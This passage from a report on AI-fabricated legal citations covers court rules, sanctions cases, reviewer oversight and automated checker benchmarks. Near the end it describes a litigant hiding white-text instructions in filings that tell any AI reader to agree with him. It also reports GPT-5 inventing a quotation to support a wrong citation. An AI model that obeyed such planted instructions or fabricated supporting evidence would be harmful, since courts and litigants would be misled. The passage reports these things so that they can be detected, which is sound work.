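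Rodriguez explains that an opponent who finds fake cases cannot ask the court for sanctions until the 21-day period ends, and cannot recover under Rule 11 the cost of finding them if the other side withdraws them in time. The opponent can expose the fakes in a brief instead, but then gives up the chance of repayment. Staying silent has risks too. ABA Journal reports that in at least two cases judges refused to award fees or grant relief to lawyers who had not pointed out an opponent's AI errors.

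### Three approaches to AI in filings

New York relies mainly on its existing rules. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to the state's court rules, effective June 1. Lawyers and parties may use AI to prepare court papers and should not have to disclose it, because their duties are the same whatever tools they use.

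Individual New York judges can go further by adopting a model rule. Under it, anyone who uses AI to prepare a court paper must review the paper carefully and independently verify that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Their signature certifies that they did the review and that the paper contains nothing fabricated.

A second approach is to require disclosure. NYSBA's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* describes a New York bill, A.8546, that would require any paper drafted with generative AI to include a separate affidavit disclosing that use and certifying that a person had reviewed the sources and verified the content. Some federal judges already have similar requirements. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks them, describes a standing order under which Judge Vernon Broderick may strike a document or impose sanctions if the certification is missing.

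Disclosure helps opponents and law clerks decide which filings to check first, and it may prompt a lawyer to ask colleagues how they did their research. But it becomes less informative as AI use spreads, because most filings will carry the same notice. Dishonest users can also omit the notice, and a lawyer who signs a filing in good faith may not know that it needs one. Cranford, who signed the false citations in *Johnson v. Dunn*, did not know that a partner had used ChatGPT. Ropes & Gray also reads Broderick's order as possibly exempting AI used only for research, and the false cases in Cranford's motions came from that kind of use.

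Florida has taken a third approach, requiring filers to make a statement about the legal authorities they cite. Several of its local courts had issued differing orders that filers disclose AI use and certify accuracy. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) replaced these orders with one statewide rule, effective June 15. Anyone who signs a filing, including people without a lawyer, represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Sanctions range from a reprimand to contempt and dismissal of the case. Local courts may no longer require disclosure of AI use.

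| | New York's model rule | New York's disclosure bill | Florida's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Papers prepared with AI | Papers drafted with generative AI | All filings |
| What the signer states | A careful review took place and nothing is fabricated | AI was used and a person verified the content | The authorities exist and are accurately cited |
| A signer who does not know a colleague used AI | May think the rule does not apply | Would leave out the affidavit | Makes the same statement as always |

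Florida's wording is strict about authorities. The signer vouches for the document's general merit only "to the best of the signer's knowledge", but the clause on authorities has no such qualification. A lawyer who mistyped one page number would technically breach that clause even after looking up every case, though a judge need not impose a sanction. Checking nothing would not breach it if the citations happened to be right.

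The phrase "accurately cited" clearly covers a wrong case number and probably an altered quotation, but it is less clear whether it covers a misstated ruling. None of the three approaches requires the signer to say that they looked for contrary precedents. Nobody appears to have measured which approach leads to the fewest false citations, although Florida's switch would allow a comparison.

### *Ayinde* and *Mazur*

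English judges rely on lawyers' general duties to the court. The High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025) dealt with two cases together. In the first, a junior barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a claim over housing for a homeless man. In the second, a solicitor had relied on research by his client, who had used AI, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist.

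The judges reasoned that chatbots such as ChatGPT cannot do reliable legal research, however convincing their answers look. Lawyers who use chatbots must therefore check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them in their work. They have the same duty when they rely on someone else's AI research, just as they would when relying on a trainee's work. The solicitor in the second case could not pass this responsibility to his client.

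Because written guidance had not been enough, the judges also said that heads of chambers, who lead groups of self-employed barristers, and managing partners of law firms must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone who provides legal services understands and follows their duties when using AI. In future cases of this kind, the court will ask whether those leaders have done so. Its scrutiny could therefore extend to the people who set a junior lawyer's training and workload. However, the court will normally ask only after somebody has noticed a false citation, and the judgment does not specify which measures would be sufficient.

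The court can admonish lawyers publicly, make them pay costs, strike out a case, refer them to their regulator, start contempt proceedings or involve the police. Kingsley Napley, which represented the law centre in the first case, reports in *Judgment handed down in “fake cases” judicial review* (2025) that the hearing focused on contempt. The judges found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but did not start them, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her supervision. They referred both lawyers to their regulators and warned that their leniency was not a precedent.

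The related case of *Mazur* concerned how much of a lawyer's work can be delegated. Only authorised people, such as solicitors, may conduct litigation in England and Wales. In 2025 the High Court held that an unauthorised employee could not do so even under a solicitor's supervision, which threatened the way many firms and law centres worked. The Court of Appeal allowed supervised delegation on 31 March 2026 in *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026). 18 St John Street Chambers' *Mazur* quotes the central passage, under which an unauthorised person may perform any litigation task for an authorised one who "retains responsibility" for it. The authorised person must also provide proper direction, management, supervision and control.

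The Court of Appeal left the details to regulators. In its *Response to Mazur v CILEX judgment* (2026), the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) promised to review its guidance. Hodge Jones & Allen's *A Year Of Litigation About ‘Conduct of Litigation’* reports that the SRA published new guidance on supervision on June 12, confirming that the authorised supervisor keeps ultimate responsibility.

*Mazur* concerned human employees, and the law does not define when an AI system stops being a lawyer's tool and starts conducting the case. Datoo asks whether a named solicitor is conducting litigation if software drafts the claim, chooses the next step and triggers the filing while the solicitor gives only nominal approval. Under the ruling's reasoning, a solicitor's name on the file should not be enough. But a court would need evidence beyond the finished claim to determine how closely the solicitor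 supervised the system.

### Limits on judges' own use

Courts also restrict how judges and their staff use AI. New York's interim policy, which Ropes & Gray dates to October 2025, allows court staff to use only approved tools and requires AI training. According to Williams, the courts' AI committee advises that judges may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment, and should check its output independently. Interim guidance for US federal courts, in place since July 2025, cautions against delegating case decisions to AI and tells users to verify its output. Guidance for judges in England and Wales advises against using AI for legal research and says they are personally responsible for whatever they issue.

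Drafting may be difficult to separate from judgment. A draft order reflects choices about which facts and arguments matter, and a judge who reads it before reaching a view may anchor on its conclusion, as the clinicians did with AI suggestions. Asking for a draft only after deciding the case would reduce this risk.

Judges also face weaker enforcement than lawyers. Neither Rule 11 nor Florida's new rule applies to a judge's order. The two federal judges who withdrew faulty orders in 2025 did so after litigants complained, but a litigant who misses such an error may have no remedy.

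### Drafter, signatory and local counsel

When several lawyers sign a document, each may assume that another has checked it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas examined this problem in unusual detail in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026). Lexos was suing Overstock over patents for changing the image of a cursor on a website. Sandeep Seth, one of Lexos's lawyers, asked ChatGPT to act as a judge and write an order denying Overstock's motion to exclude an expert. He then pasted the authorities ChatGPT cited into his brief. The court found faults with every case cited in the brief, apart from general references to the standard for expert evidence. Some of the false material also went into a second brief.

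Five lawyers had signed both briefs, and none had checked the citations. Overstock's lawyers exposed the errors in their reply.

| Lawyer | Role | Reviewed Seth's brief? | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth | Drafter | Did not check ChatGPT's cases | $5,000 |
| Christopher Joe | Lead lawyer | Never read it | $3,000 |
| Kenneth Kula | Senior lawyer | Never read it | $3,000 |
| David Cooper | Local counsel, who filed it | Read it but did not check the cases | $1,000 |
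| Michael Doell | Junior associate | Made small corrections only | None |

Cooper's fine is calculated from the $12,000 total reported by Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026). The judge held that all five had broken Rule 11, because a signer cannot delegate the duty of inquiry, and set each penalty by relative fault. Joe and Kula argued that their firm banned AI and that they had no reason to suspect Seth, who worked elsewhere. The judge replied that they could have declined to sign. Joe and Kula also showed no remorse, whereas Cooper acknowledged his duty and described new checks at his firm.

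Doell's only punishment was the public criticism in the order. His superiors had told him to make technical edits, not to question a lawyer with 30 years' experience, and the judge considered his position "untenable". The leniency seems fair, but he was the only one of his firm's three signers who had read the brief, so he was probably best placed there to notice the false cases. A fine cannot give a junior lawyer the permission he needs to check a senior colleague's work.

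Local counsel are lawyers admitted to a court who sponsor colleagues from elsewhere. Judges give filings more credit because a familiar local lawyer has signed them, but that lawyer often receives the draft on the day it is due, as Cooper did. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a more lenient order in Delaware. A federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated rules of professional conduct over AI-generated authorities in a brief. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but none on the local counsel, who said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

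Leniency gives lawyers a reason to admit mistakes quickly. But if courts excuse local counsel because they received a draft late, local counsel have less reason to insist on seeing drafts earlier, and their signatures add little protection.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania gave different penalties to two lawyers who shared responsibility. The court said they had cited at least eight authorities that were misquoted, irrelevant or did not support the point. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that one had to pay $4,000 to a nonprofit legal service, while the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group as a lesson to others.

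### From a warning to the loss of a case

Some judges only warn lawyers that another false citation may bring sanctions. Rodriguez found that fines on individual lawyers under Rule 11 ranged from $250 to $7,500. Orders to pay the other side's legal fees were often larger, up to $85,567.75 in one case. Judges have also struck out briefs, removed lawyers from cases and required them to report themselves to disciplinary authorities.

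Punishments vary widely. In May 2026 a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on AI and create clear procedures at her firm (Bloomberg Law, *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge*, 2026). That month an Indiana judge reduced a recommended $7,500 sanction to $2,000 (Konnath, *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance*, 2026). In Ohio, a judge held two lawyers in contempt, imposed $7,500 in sanctions and referred them for discipline over what he called the "most egregious" violations he had seen (Mealey's, 2026). Some of this variation reflects differences in conduct, but it also makes penalties hard to predict.

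The most severe sanction is to end the case, as Judge Failla did in *Flycatcher* after repeated false citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge who had imposed such a sanction later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the false citations. Lawyers notice when a court ends a case, but much of the loss falls on the client, who usually had no way to check the brief.

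### Do sanctions deter?

Rodriguez draws on the theory that deterrence depends on how certain, severe and swift a punishment is. He proposes to make punishment more certain by applying the reasonable-lawyer test everywhere, swifter by removing the 21-day period for false AI citations, and more severe by letting judges award legal fees more freely.

A lawyer who thought only about money would skip the check if:

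cost of checking > chance of a fake × chance that someone catches it × loss if caught

Suppose that looking up 40 citations takes 80 minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, so the check costs $400, and that the opponent or the court catches half of all briefs with an invented citation. At GPT-5.1's error rate, 93% of unchecked 40-citation briefs would contain one, so checking is worthwhile if the lawyer expects to lose more than about $860 when caught. If only one citation in 4,940 were invented, that loss would have to be about $100,000. Ordinary fines would then be far too small to make checking worthwhile, although the threat of losing a licence might be enough. Unchecked briefs would also do much less harm, at least through invented cases.

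Many lawyers in the recorded cases made no such calculation. Schwartz, in *Mata v. Avianca*, did not know that ChatGPT could invent cases. Seth made a similar claim two years later, and said he had meant to check but did not while his mother and aunt were dying. A larger fine does little to stop a lawyer from forgetting. Publicity can inform lawyers who do not know the risk, and UNC Law Library found that other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times by June 2026. The Kansas judge thought any competent lawyer should have known of the risk by the time Seth filed.

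Liu and colleagues found that filings with fabricated citations kept increasing each year despite sanctions, which they call reactive and unevenly applied. Rodriguez goes further and concludes that sanctions have failed to deter. One judge likewise wrote that earlier penalties "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent". But judges don't see the lawyers who were deterred, such as those who looked up their cases because they had read about *Mata*.

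AI use rose over the same period, from about 1% to about 18% in the sample of federal complaints that Williams cites. If recorded cases had grown ninefold while AI use grew 18-fold, the number of recorded cases per AI-assisted filing would have halved. That could mean that sanctions worked, that models improved, or that courts caught a smaller share of the fakes.

The complaints are also not a good measure of how many briefs could have contained a false citation, because complaints usually cite much less law than briefs and detection software makes mistakes. About 60% of the 1,058 US cases that UNC Law Library counted in Charlotin's database by June involved people without lawyers, who have no licence to lose and may never read a sanctions order.

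To measure deterrence, researchers would have to estimate how many false citations lawyers would have filed without sanctions. They could compare random samples of briefs from courts that punish carelessness with samples from courts that punish only bad faith, before and after AI tools became common. If sanctions deter, false citations should have risen less in the stricter courts. The comparison would be imperfect because lawyers in those courts may differ in other ways, but it would be better evidence than a count of people caught.

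### Answering for an error and preventing it

A court can establish who is responsible for a false citation without making the next one less likely. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human operator, who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Investigators and journalists stressed the pilots' mistakes, but automation had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then suddenly returned control to them in an emergency.

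Her argument applies well to some legal reviewers. A lawyer who must approve 300 AI-drafted lawsuits in a day did not choose the software or the target, but her name is on every claim. Punishing her would leave the software and the target in place, and her employer could hire someone else to sign. The judge in *Lexos* recognised that Doell was in a similar position.

The argument fits Seth poorly, because he chose to use ChatGPT, had weeks rather than seconds, and could have searched for the cases, asked colleagues for help or requested more time. Defenders of liability reply that it gives people like him a reason to check, and that a lawyer can usually verify a citation more easily than anyone else. Liability also gives a reviewer grounds to resist a bad workload, because "I could lose my licence" is a stronger objection than "I would like more time". If courts excused lawyers whenever software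 made the error, firms would have less reason to pay for checking.

That reply holds only if the reviewer can act on the incentive. In Recchia's experiments, people offered money for right answers still accepted wrong AI output, so a stronger motive may not help with errors that are hard to see. Liability is therefore more likely to prevent invented cases than missed precedents, and more likely to work on a partner who sets the workload than on an associate who has to accept it. The Kansas judge's order against Joe, who managed his firm, reflects this. She fined him $3,000 and gave him until the end of February 2026 to explain in a filing how the firm would ensure its citations were accurate.

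## Changes that help reviewers catch more

The threat of a fine gives lawyers a reason to check AI output but does not make them better at checking. Other remedies change what reviewers see, in what order, with what tools and for how long. Most of these remedies address honest errors, and few deal with someone who wants an error to pass.

### Showing the source beside the claim

An AI tool can show the passage behind each claim, so the reviewer compares two short texts instead of searching a long one. The Los Angeles assistant for default judgments does this, and Worledge and colleagues found it made students faster and more accurate. But they tested the whole assistant, so the result does not show how much the links to the case file contributed.

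*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to help people judge AI answers about three news articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and a third had an AI-written explanation. Both the paragraphs and the explanation saved time. People with the paragraphs judged about as accurately as those with the article, but people with the explanation caught fewer of the wrong answers. The paragraphs gave people evidence independent of the AI, which the explanation did not. For complex answers, the full article may still be safer.

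Highlighting can also make reviewers faster but less likely to catch errors. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Those who saw answers in which the model had highlighted the facts it relied on took 47 seconds per answer, compared with 62 for the others. They recognised 84% of the right answers, compared with 79%, but only 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 72%. At those rates, highlighting gives more correct verdicts overall if fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong, but it lets more errors through whatever the proportion.

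A tool that prints the cited passage next to the claim should work better than one that puts it behind a link, because citations can reassure people who never open them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones, and trusted them less after checking the citations. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted an AI fact-checker more also used the underlying evidence less. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which participants rarely clicked on source links.

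The evidence still favours sources over explanations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while source links were associated with less over-reliance. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) found that people rated wrong claims about data as less accurate when they could see the analysis behind each claim.

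A tool can also mark the parts of an answer that are most likely to be wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw uncertainty marked on specific relations within an answer searched the web about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Without the marking, people searched about equally often in both cases. Better models may not make errors easier to spot. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested seven models and found that larger and more heavily trained ones were more accurate, but their justifications made wrong answers no easier to recognise.

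These displays take reviewers little effort to use, but they mainly help catch errors in what the tool included. They can't show a passage from a precedent the tool never found.

### Reaching an answer independently

Reviewers who work out their own answer before seeing the AI's have something to compare it with. In the experiment on skin conditions, clinicians deferred less to the AI when they formed their own view first. Recchia and colleagues mention delaying the AI's answer as a proposed remedy for confirmation bias. But an initial guess offers little protection to people who know too little to make a good one, and in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, stating a view first did not help freelancers outperform GPT-4.

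Before opening an AI-written memo, a lawyer could spend ten minutes listing the statute and cases they expect to see in it, rather than doing the whole task first. This can catch some omissions, because the lawyer will notice if the memo leaves out something on the list. Another option is to show reviewers reasons the AI might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which this reduced over-reliance more than the usual explanations supporting the AI's answer did.

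A second reviewer also needs an independent view. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Lunsford could not have relied on Reeves's review if he had received the draft without knowing about it. Independent review roughly doubles the cost, but comparing the two reviewers' lists also gives an estimate of how many faults the document contained:

estimated faults ≈ faults the first found × faults the second found ÷ faults both found

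If one lawyer finds eight faults, another finds six and four appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 (8 × 6 ÷ 4). Together they have found ten, so about two remain undetected. The estimate will be too low if both lawyers tend to miss the same kinds of fault.

Independent reviewers will sometimes disagree about what counts as a fault. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, had three legal analysts judge whether the cited authority supported the point in ten citations from court opinions and ten from briefs. All three agreed on nine of the citations from opinions and eight of those from briefs. Someone then has to settle the disagreements, but the disputed citations are also the ones that most deserve a closer look.

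Checklists help reviewers who might otherwise skip a step. A checklist may be one reason the students in Los Angeles caught more of the serious defects than the court did, although they also had more time. For citations, Hicks matches each kind of mistake with a check. A database lookup exposes a fake case, a careful reading exposes a misstated one, and a citator shows whether later decisions have overturned a case. Only a lawyer who knows the client's case is likely to notice that a draft gives up a point the client needed. A list like this would discourage reviewers from treating a successful lookup as proof that a citation is sound.

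Reviewers can tick boxes on a checklist without looking at the sources. Requiring them to write down the page and words that support each citation takes longer, but makes the checklist harder to complete dishonestly or in a hurry.

### More time and better training

Extra time should help most when reviewers have the right documents but are too rushed to read them properly. Giving the Los Angeles court's lawyers up to ten minutes for each default judgment request, instead of about four, would take at most 3,000 more hours a year. The court appears to grant roughly 1,200 requests a year wrongly. If the lawyers caught 73% of these, the rate students achieved with a checklist and no AI, the court would avoid about 870 wrongful judgments a year, using up to three and a half extra hours for each one avoided. That estimate is based on very few serious defects, but the extra time looks small next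 to the harm of a wrongful judgment.

Judging by the results of Recchia's freelancers, extra time alone does not make up for missing knowledge. Spreading that time evenly is also wasteful. A lawyer could quickly look up every citation in a brief, then spend the remaining hour reading the three or four cases the argument depends on.

Training is less certain to help, and the trial with Pakistani doctors could not show whether their training had done so. Reviewers tend not to notice when AI has misled them, so practice that shows them which errors they missed may be more useful than a lecture on automation bias.

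### Measuring detection with planted errors

An organisation can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in their work. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Hopkins, a British public-sector practitioner with a background in operational risk, argues in *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back* that organisations should know whether reviewers catch realistic failures under normal working conditions.

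Suppose a law firm plants 50 faults in drafts over several months and its reviewers catch 40. The estimated detection rate *d* is 40 ÷ 50, or 80%. With *n* planted faults, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(*d* × (1 − *d*) ÷ *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.11

The true rate is therefore probably between 69% and 91%. Halving the margin would take four times as many faults, or 200.

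An overall rate can also hide a serious weakness. If the 50 faults included ten of each of the five types of citation fault, the reviewers could have caught 38 of the other 40 faults but only two of the ten misstated rulings. Ten cases are too few to give a precise rate, but the firm would know to examine how reviewers check rulings next.

The firm can also use the result to estimate how many real errors remain. If the reviewers found eight real errors in the same drafts and caught 80% of those present, there were about ten, so they missed about two. At the ends of the range, they would have missed about one or about four. This estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, because easier ones would make the reviewers seem better than they are.

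Planting errors takes little more than the time needed to write and track them, and it may help reviewers stay alert by making errors less rare. However, a planted error could end up in a real filing. Hopkins describes *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*, in which a Florida lawyer told an appeals court that he had found and removed the fabricated authorities from an AI-generated draft, but the uncorrected draft still reached the court. Firms that plant errors have even more reason than others to follow Hopkins's recommendation to tie each approval to a specific version of a document, so that later changes are visible.

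### Automated citation checkers

Software can check far more citations than a person can. For their June 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues collected 1,300 short excerpts and reserved 390 of them for testing such software. They took 1,000 of the excerpts from appeal briefs filed before ChatGPT existed and planted the five types of citation fault in half of those. The other 300 were AI-written statements of what a case had decided.

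The models could search CourtListener and the web, open an opinion and look for words in it. They kept a running record of which citations, quotations and rulings seemed correct, false or still uncertain, and had up to 30 steps per excerpt. With these tools, GPT-5 flagged 84.4% of the planted faults (its recall), compared with 58.2% without them. Its precision was only 40.8%, so most of its flags were false alarms. The F1 score combines the two measures:

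F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 40.8 × 84.4 ÷ 125.2 ≈ 55.0%

F1 lies closer to the lower of the two figures, so a checker cannot get a high score just by flagging everything. The researchers also tested a newer system, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running the model Opus 4.8, which missed more faults but raised far fewer false alarms:

| Checker | Recall | Precision | F1 | False alarms per 100 faults present |
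|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search tools | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% | 122 |
| GPT-5 without search tools | 58.2% | 36.9% | 45.2% | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search tools | 66.9% | 16.9% | 27.0% | 329 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% | 20 |

GPT-5 found every nonexistent case and mismatched name, 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misstated rulings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. An earlier blog post by Liu and colleagues reported recall of 82.8% overall and 18.2% for wrong page numbers.

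False alarms would probably be a bigger problem for a clerk than they were in the test. About a quarter of the citations in the full collection had a planted fault. If the test excerpts had the same mix, GPT-5 raised roughly 40 false alarms for every 100 sound citations, and Claude Code raised about six. A 40-citation brief written by GPT-5.1 would contain 2.6 false citations on average. GPT-5 would flag those and about 15 sound ones. At five minutes per flag, a clerk would need almost 90 minutes to resolve them. Looking up all 40 by hand would take 80 minutes, although GPT-5 would also have checked the quotations and rulings. With Claude Code, the clerk would need about 25 minutes but would miss roughly one false citation in nine.

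The F1 score treats a missed fault and a false alarm as equally bad, but users may not. A lawyer filing one important brief may accept 15 false alarms to avoid a sanction. A clerk screening hundreds of filings may prefer the checker with fewer alarms, because people start to dismiss flags when they keep checking them and finding nothing wrong.

Some of GPT-5's apparent false alarms were correct. It found more than ten typos that the people who wrote the briefs had missed, and the researchers updated their answer key. Many of its misses look fixable. Of the missed faults that the researchers examined, 36.7% occurred because GPT-5 ran out of steps, sometimes after repeating the same search. Another 30.6% came from failures such as stopping before it had checked every citation.

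The test was easier than real work in one respect, because half of the excerpts had at most two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had over 1,000. The planted faults may also differ from those in real filings. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a free checker that its developers tried on 26 real filings with false citations. The checker takes about eight minutes per document, but the announcement gives no detection rate. Black's *Fighting Hallucinations* lists commercial checkers priced from free to $19.99 or more per document, but gives no accuracy figures.

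### Whether a checker shares the drafter's blind spots

A checker that looks up citations in a database can catch an invented case even if it uses the same model that wrote the brief, because the database is independent of the model. When the checker judges whether a case supports a point, it relies on the same kind of language model as the drafter, so it may make the same mistakes.

Verma tested this judgment with 14 set-ups of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He took real citations and replaced either the whole case or only the page number, then gave each model the text at the new location. The models caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Missing page numbers cannot explain this result, because the models were given the text of the cited page.

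The AI checkers tended to accept a page if it dealt with the right topic. In one example, a brief quoted a rule about reading a company's statements in context, but the cited page discussed competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported it with a quotation that was not on the page. About two-thirds of the GPT-5 misses that Verma analysed involved invented support of this kind. A lawyer who read only the checker's explanation would probably have believed it.

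Instructions to check the exact page raised GPT-5's detection rate for wrong pages in court opinions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but also raised the share of sound citations it wrongly flagged from 11.6% to 16.9%. Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5.4, when set to reason at length, still missed 40% of the wrong pages in court opinions. Models released since then may do better, but the test does not include them.

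All three companies' models had the same weakness, which suggests that switching to another company's model would not remove it, though they may not all have missed the same citations. In Demir's study, requiring two different types of model to agree halved the number of wrong citations. Neither Verma nor Liu and colleagues had a model check its own draft, so the size of any shared blind spot remains uncertain.

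Simple software can catch some citation errors that AI models miss. In 92% of the cases where GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a quotation, the quoted words were not on that page, so an ordinary text search would have caught the error.

### Case law behind paywalls

Neither people nor software can check an opinion they cannot open. American court opinions are in the public domain, but no free service has all of them. PACER, the federal courts' system, charges by the page. Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* explains that some unpublished opinions are hard or impossible to get without Westlaw or Lexis. A self-represented litigant who cannot find such a case may be unable to tell whether an opponent invented it.

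The paywalls lead automated checkers to make two kinds of error. Some checkers flag real citations as fake because the free database lacks the case. The test by Liu and colleagues included 132 correct citations that CourtListener did not return. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5. Of the citations it did not flag, GPT-5 confirmed 40 through further searches. Checkers also miss wrong page numbers when free copies lack the official pagination. About a fifth of the opinions that the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

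Canada has gone further towards free access. CanLII, a nonprofit database run by the country's law societies, covers every jurisdiction and has nearly all decisions since 2001. An Ontario tribunal has said that checking whether an AI-cited case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". But CanLII did not allow automated agents to use it when Liu and colleagues wrote their blog post.

In the United States, CourtListener already lets developers check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. Hicks reports that the Free Law Project, which runs CourtListener, is building a free citator and will soon add filings from courts in five states. Better access would help honest filers and let an opponent without a paid subscription check a dishonest lawyer's brief.

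### Checks that do not rely on the user's honesty

Source links, checklists, training, extra review time and citation checkers won't stop a lawyer from citing a case they know is fake. An independent second reviewer can help, but only if that person is honest and free to refuse approval. Planting errors in the work can expose a reviewer who signs without looking, because that reviewer will catch almost none of them. But a firm that wants quick approvals has no reason to run this test, so a client, insurer or regulator would have to require it.

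Court screening applies to every filer, whatever their intentions. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts use software to flag possible faults at or before filing, which would also give clerks more time to help people without lawyers. Companies already offer such software. eCourtDate's *AI Detection* advertises a product that checks citations and flags questionable filings for a person to review, but the advertisement is not evidence that the product works.

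National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) proposes that filers attach a copy of every case they cite and that the court's system reject filings with missing copies. The proposal depends on invented cases having no text to attach, but in *Mata v. Avianca* the lawyers submitted excerpts of fake opinions that ChatGPT had written. The court's software would therefore have to compare each copy with one from a reliable source. The attached cases would still help an opponent who has no subscription to a legal database.

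Automatic rejection would also block many briefs whose citations are all real. If CourtListener lacks about 10% of real citations and the gaps fall at random, a brief with 40 real citations has a 99% chance of including at least one that is missing from the database. Courts that rely on free data should therefore use screening to choose which filings a clerk examines, rather than to reject filings automatically.

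Some users will try to deceive the software. In *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, a litigant without a lawyer hid instructions in tiny white text in his filings, directing any AI system that read them to agree with him. The trick failed because the Connecticut court was not using AI to decide the matter. A plain database lookup would not follow such instructions, but a court that screens filings with a language model would have to remove hidden text first.

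A dishonest filer could also run a public checker in advance and replace every case it flagged. That would at least force the filer to cite real cases, which an opponent can read. But citation screening does not address forged evidence, missing precedents or debt claims that cite no cases. In *Arbuckle v Tanner*, a party filed AI-generated court transcripts bearing the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber. Opposing lawyers exposed the forgery by contacting the transcriber and getting an independent transcript, which differed in 39 places.
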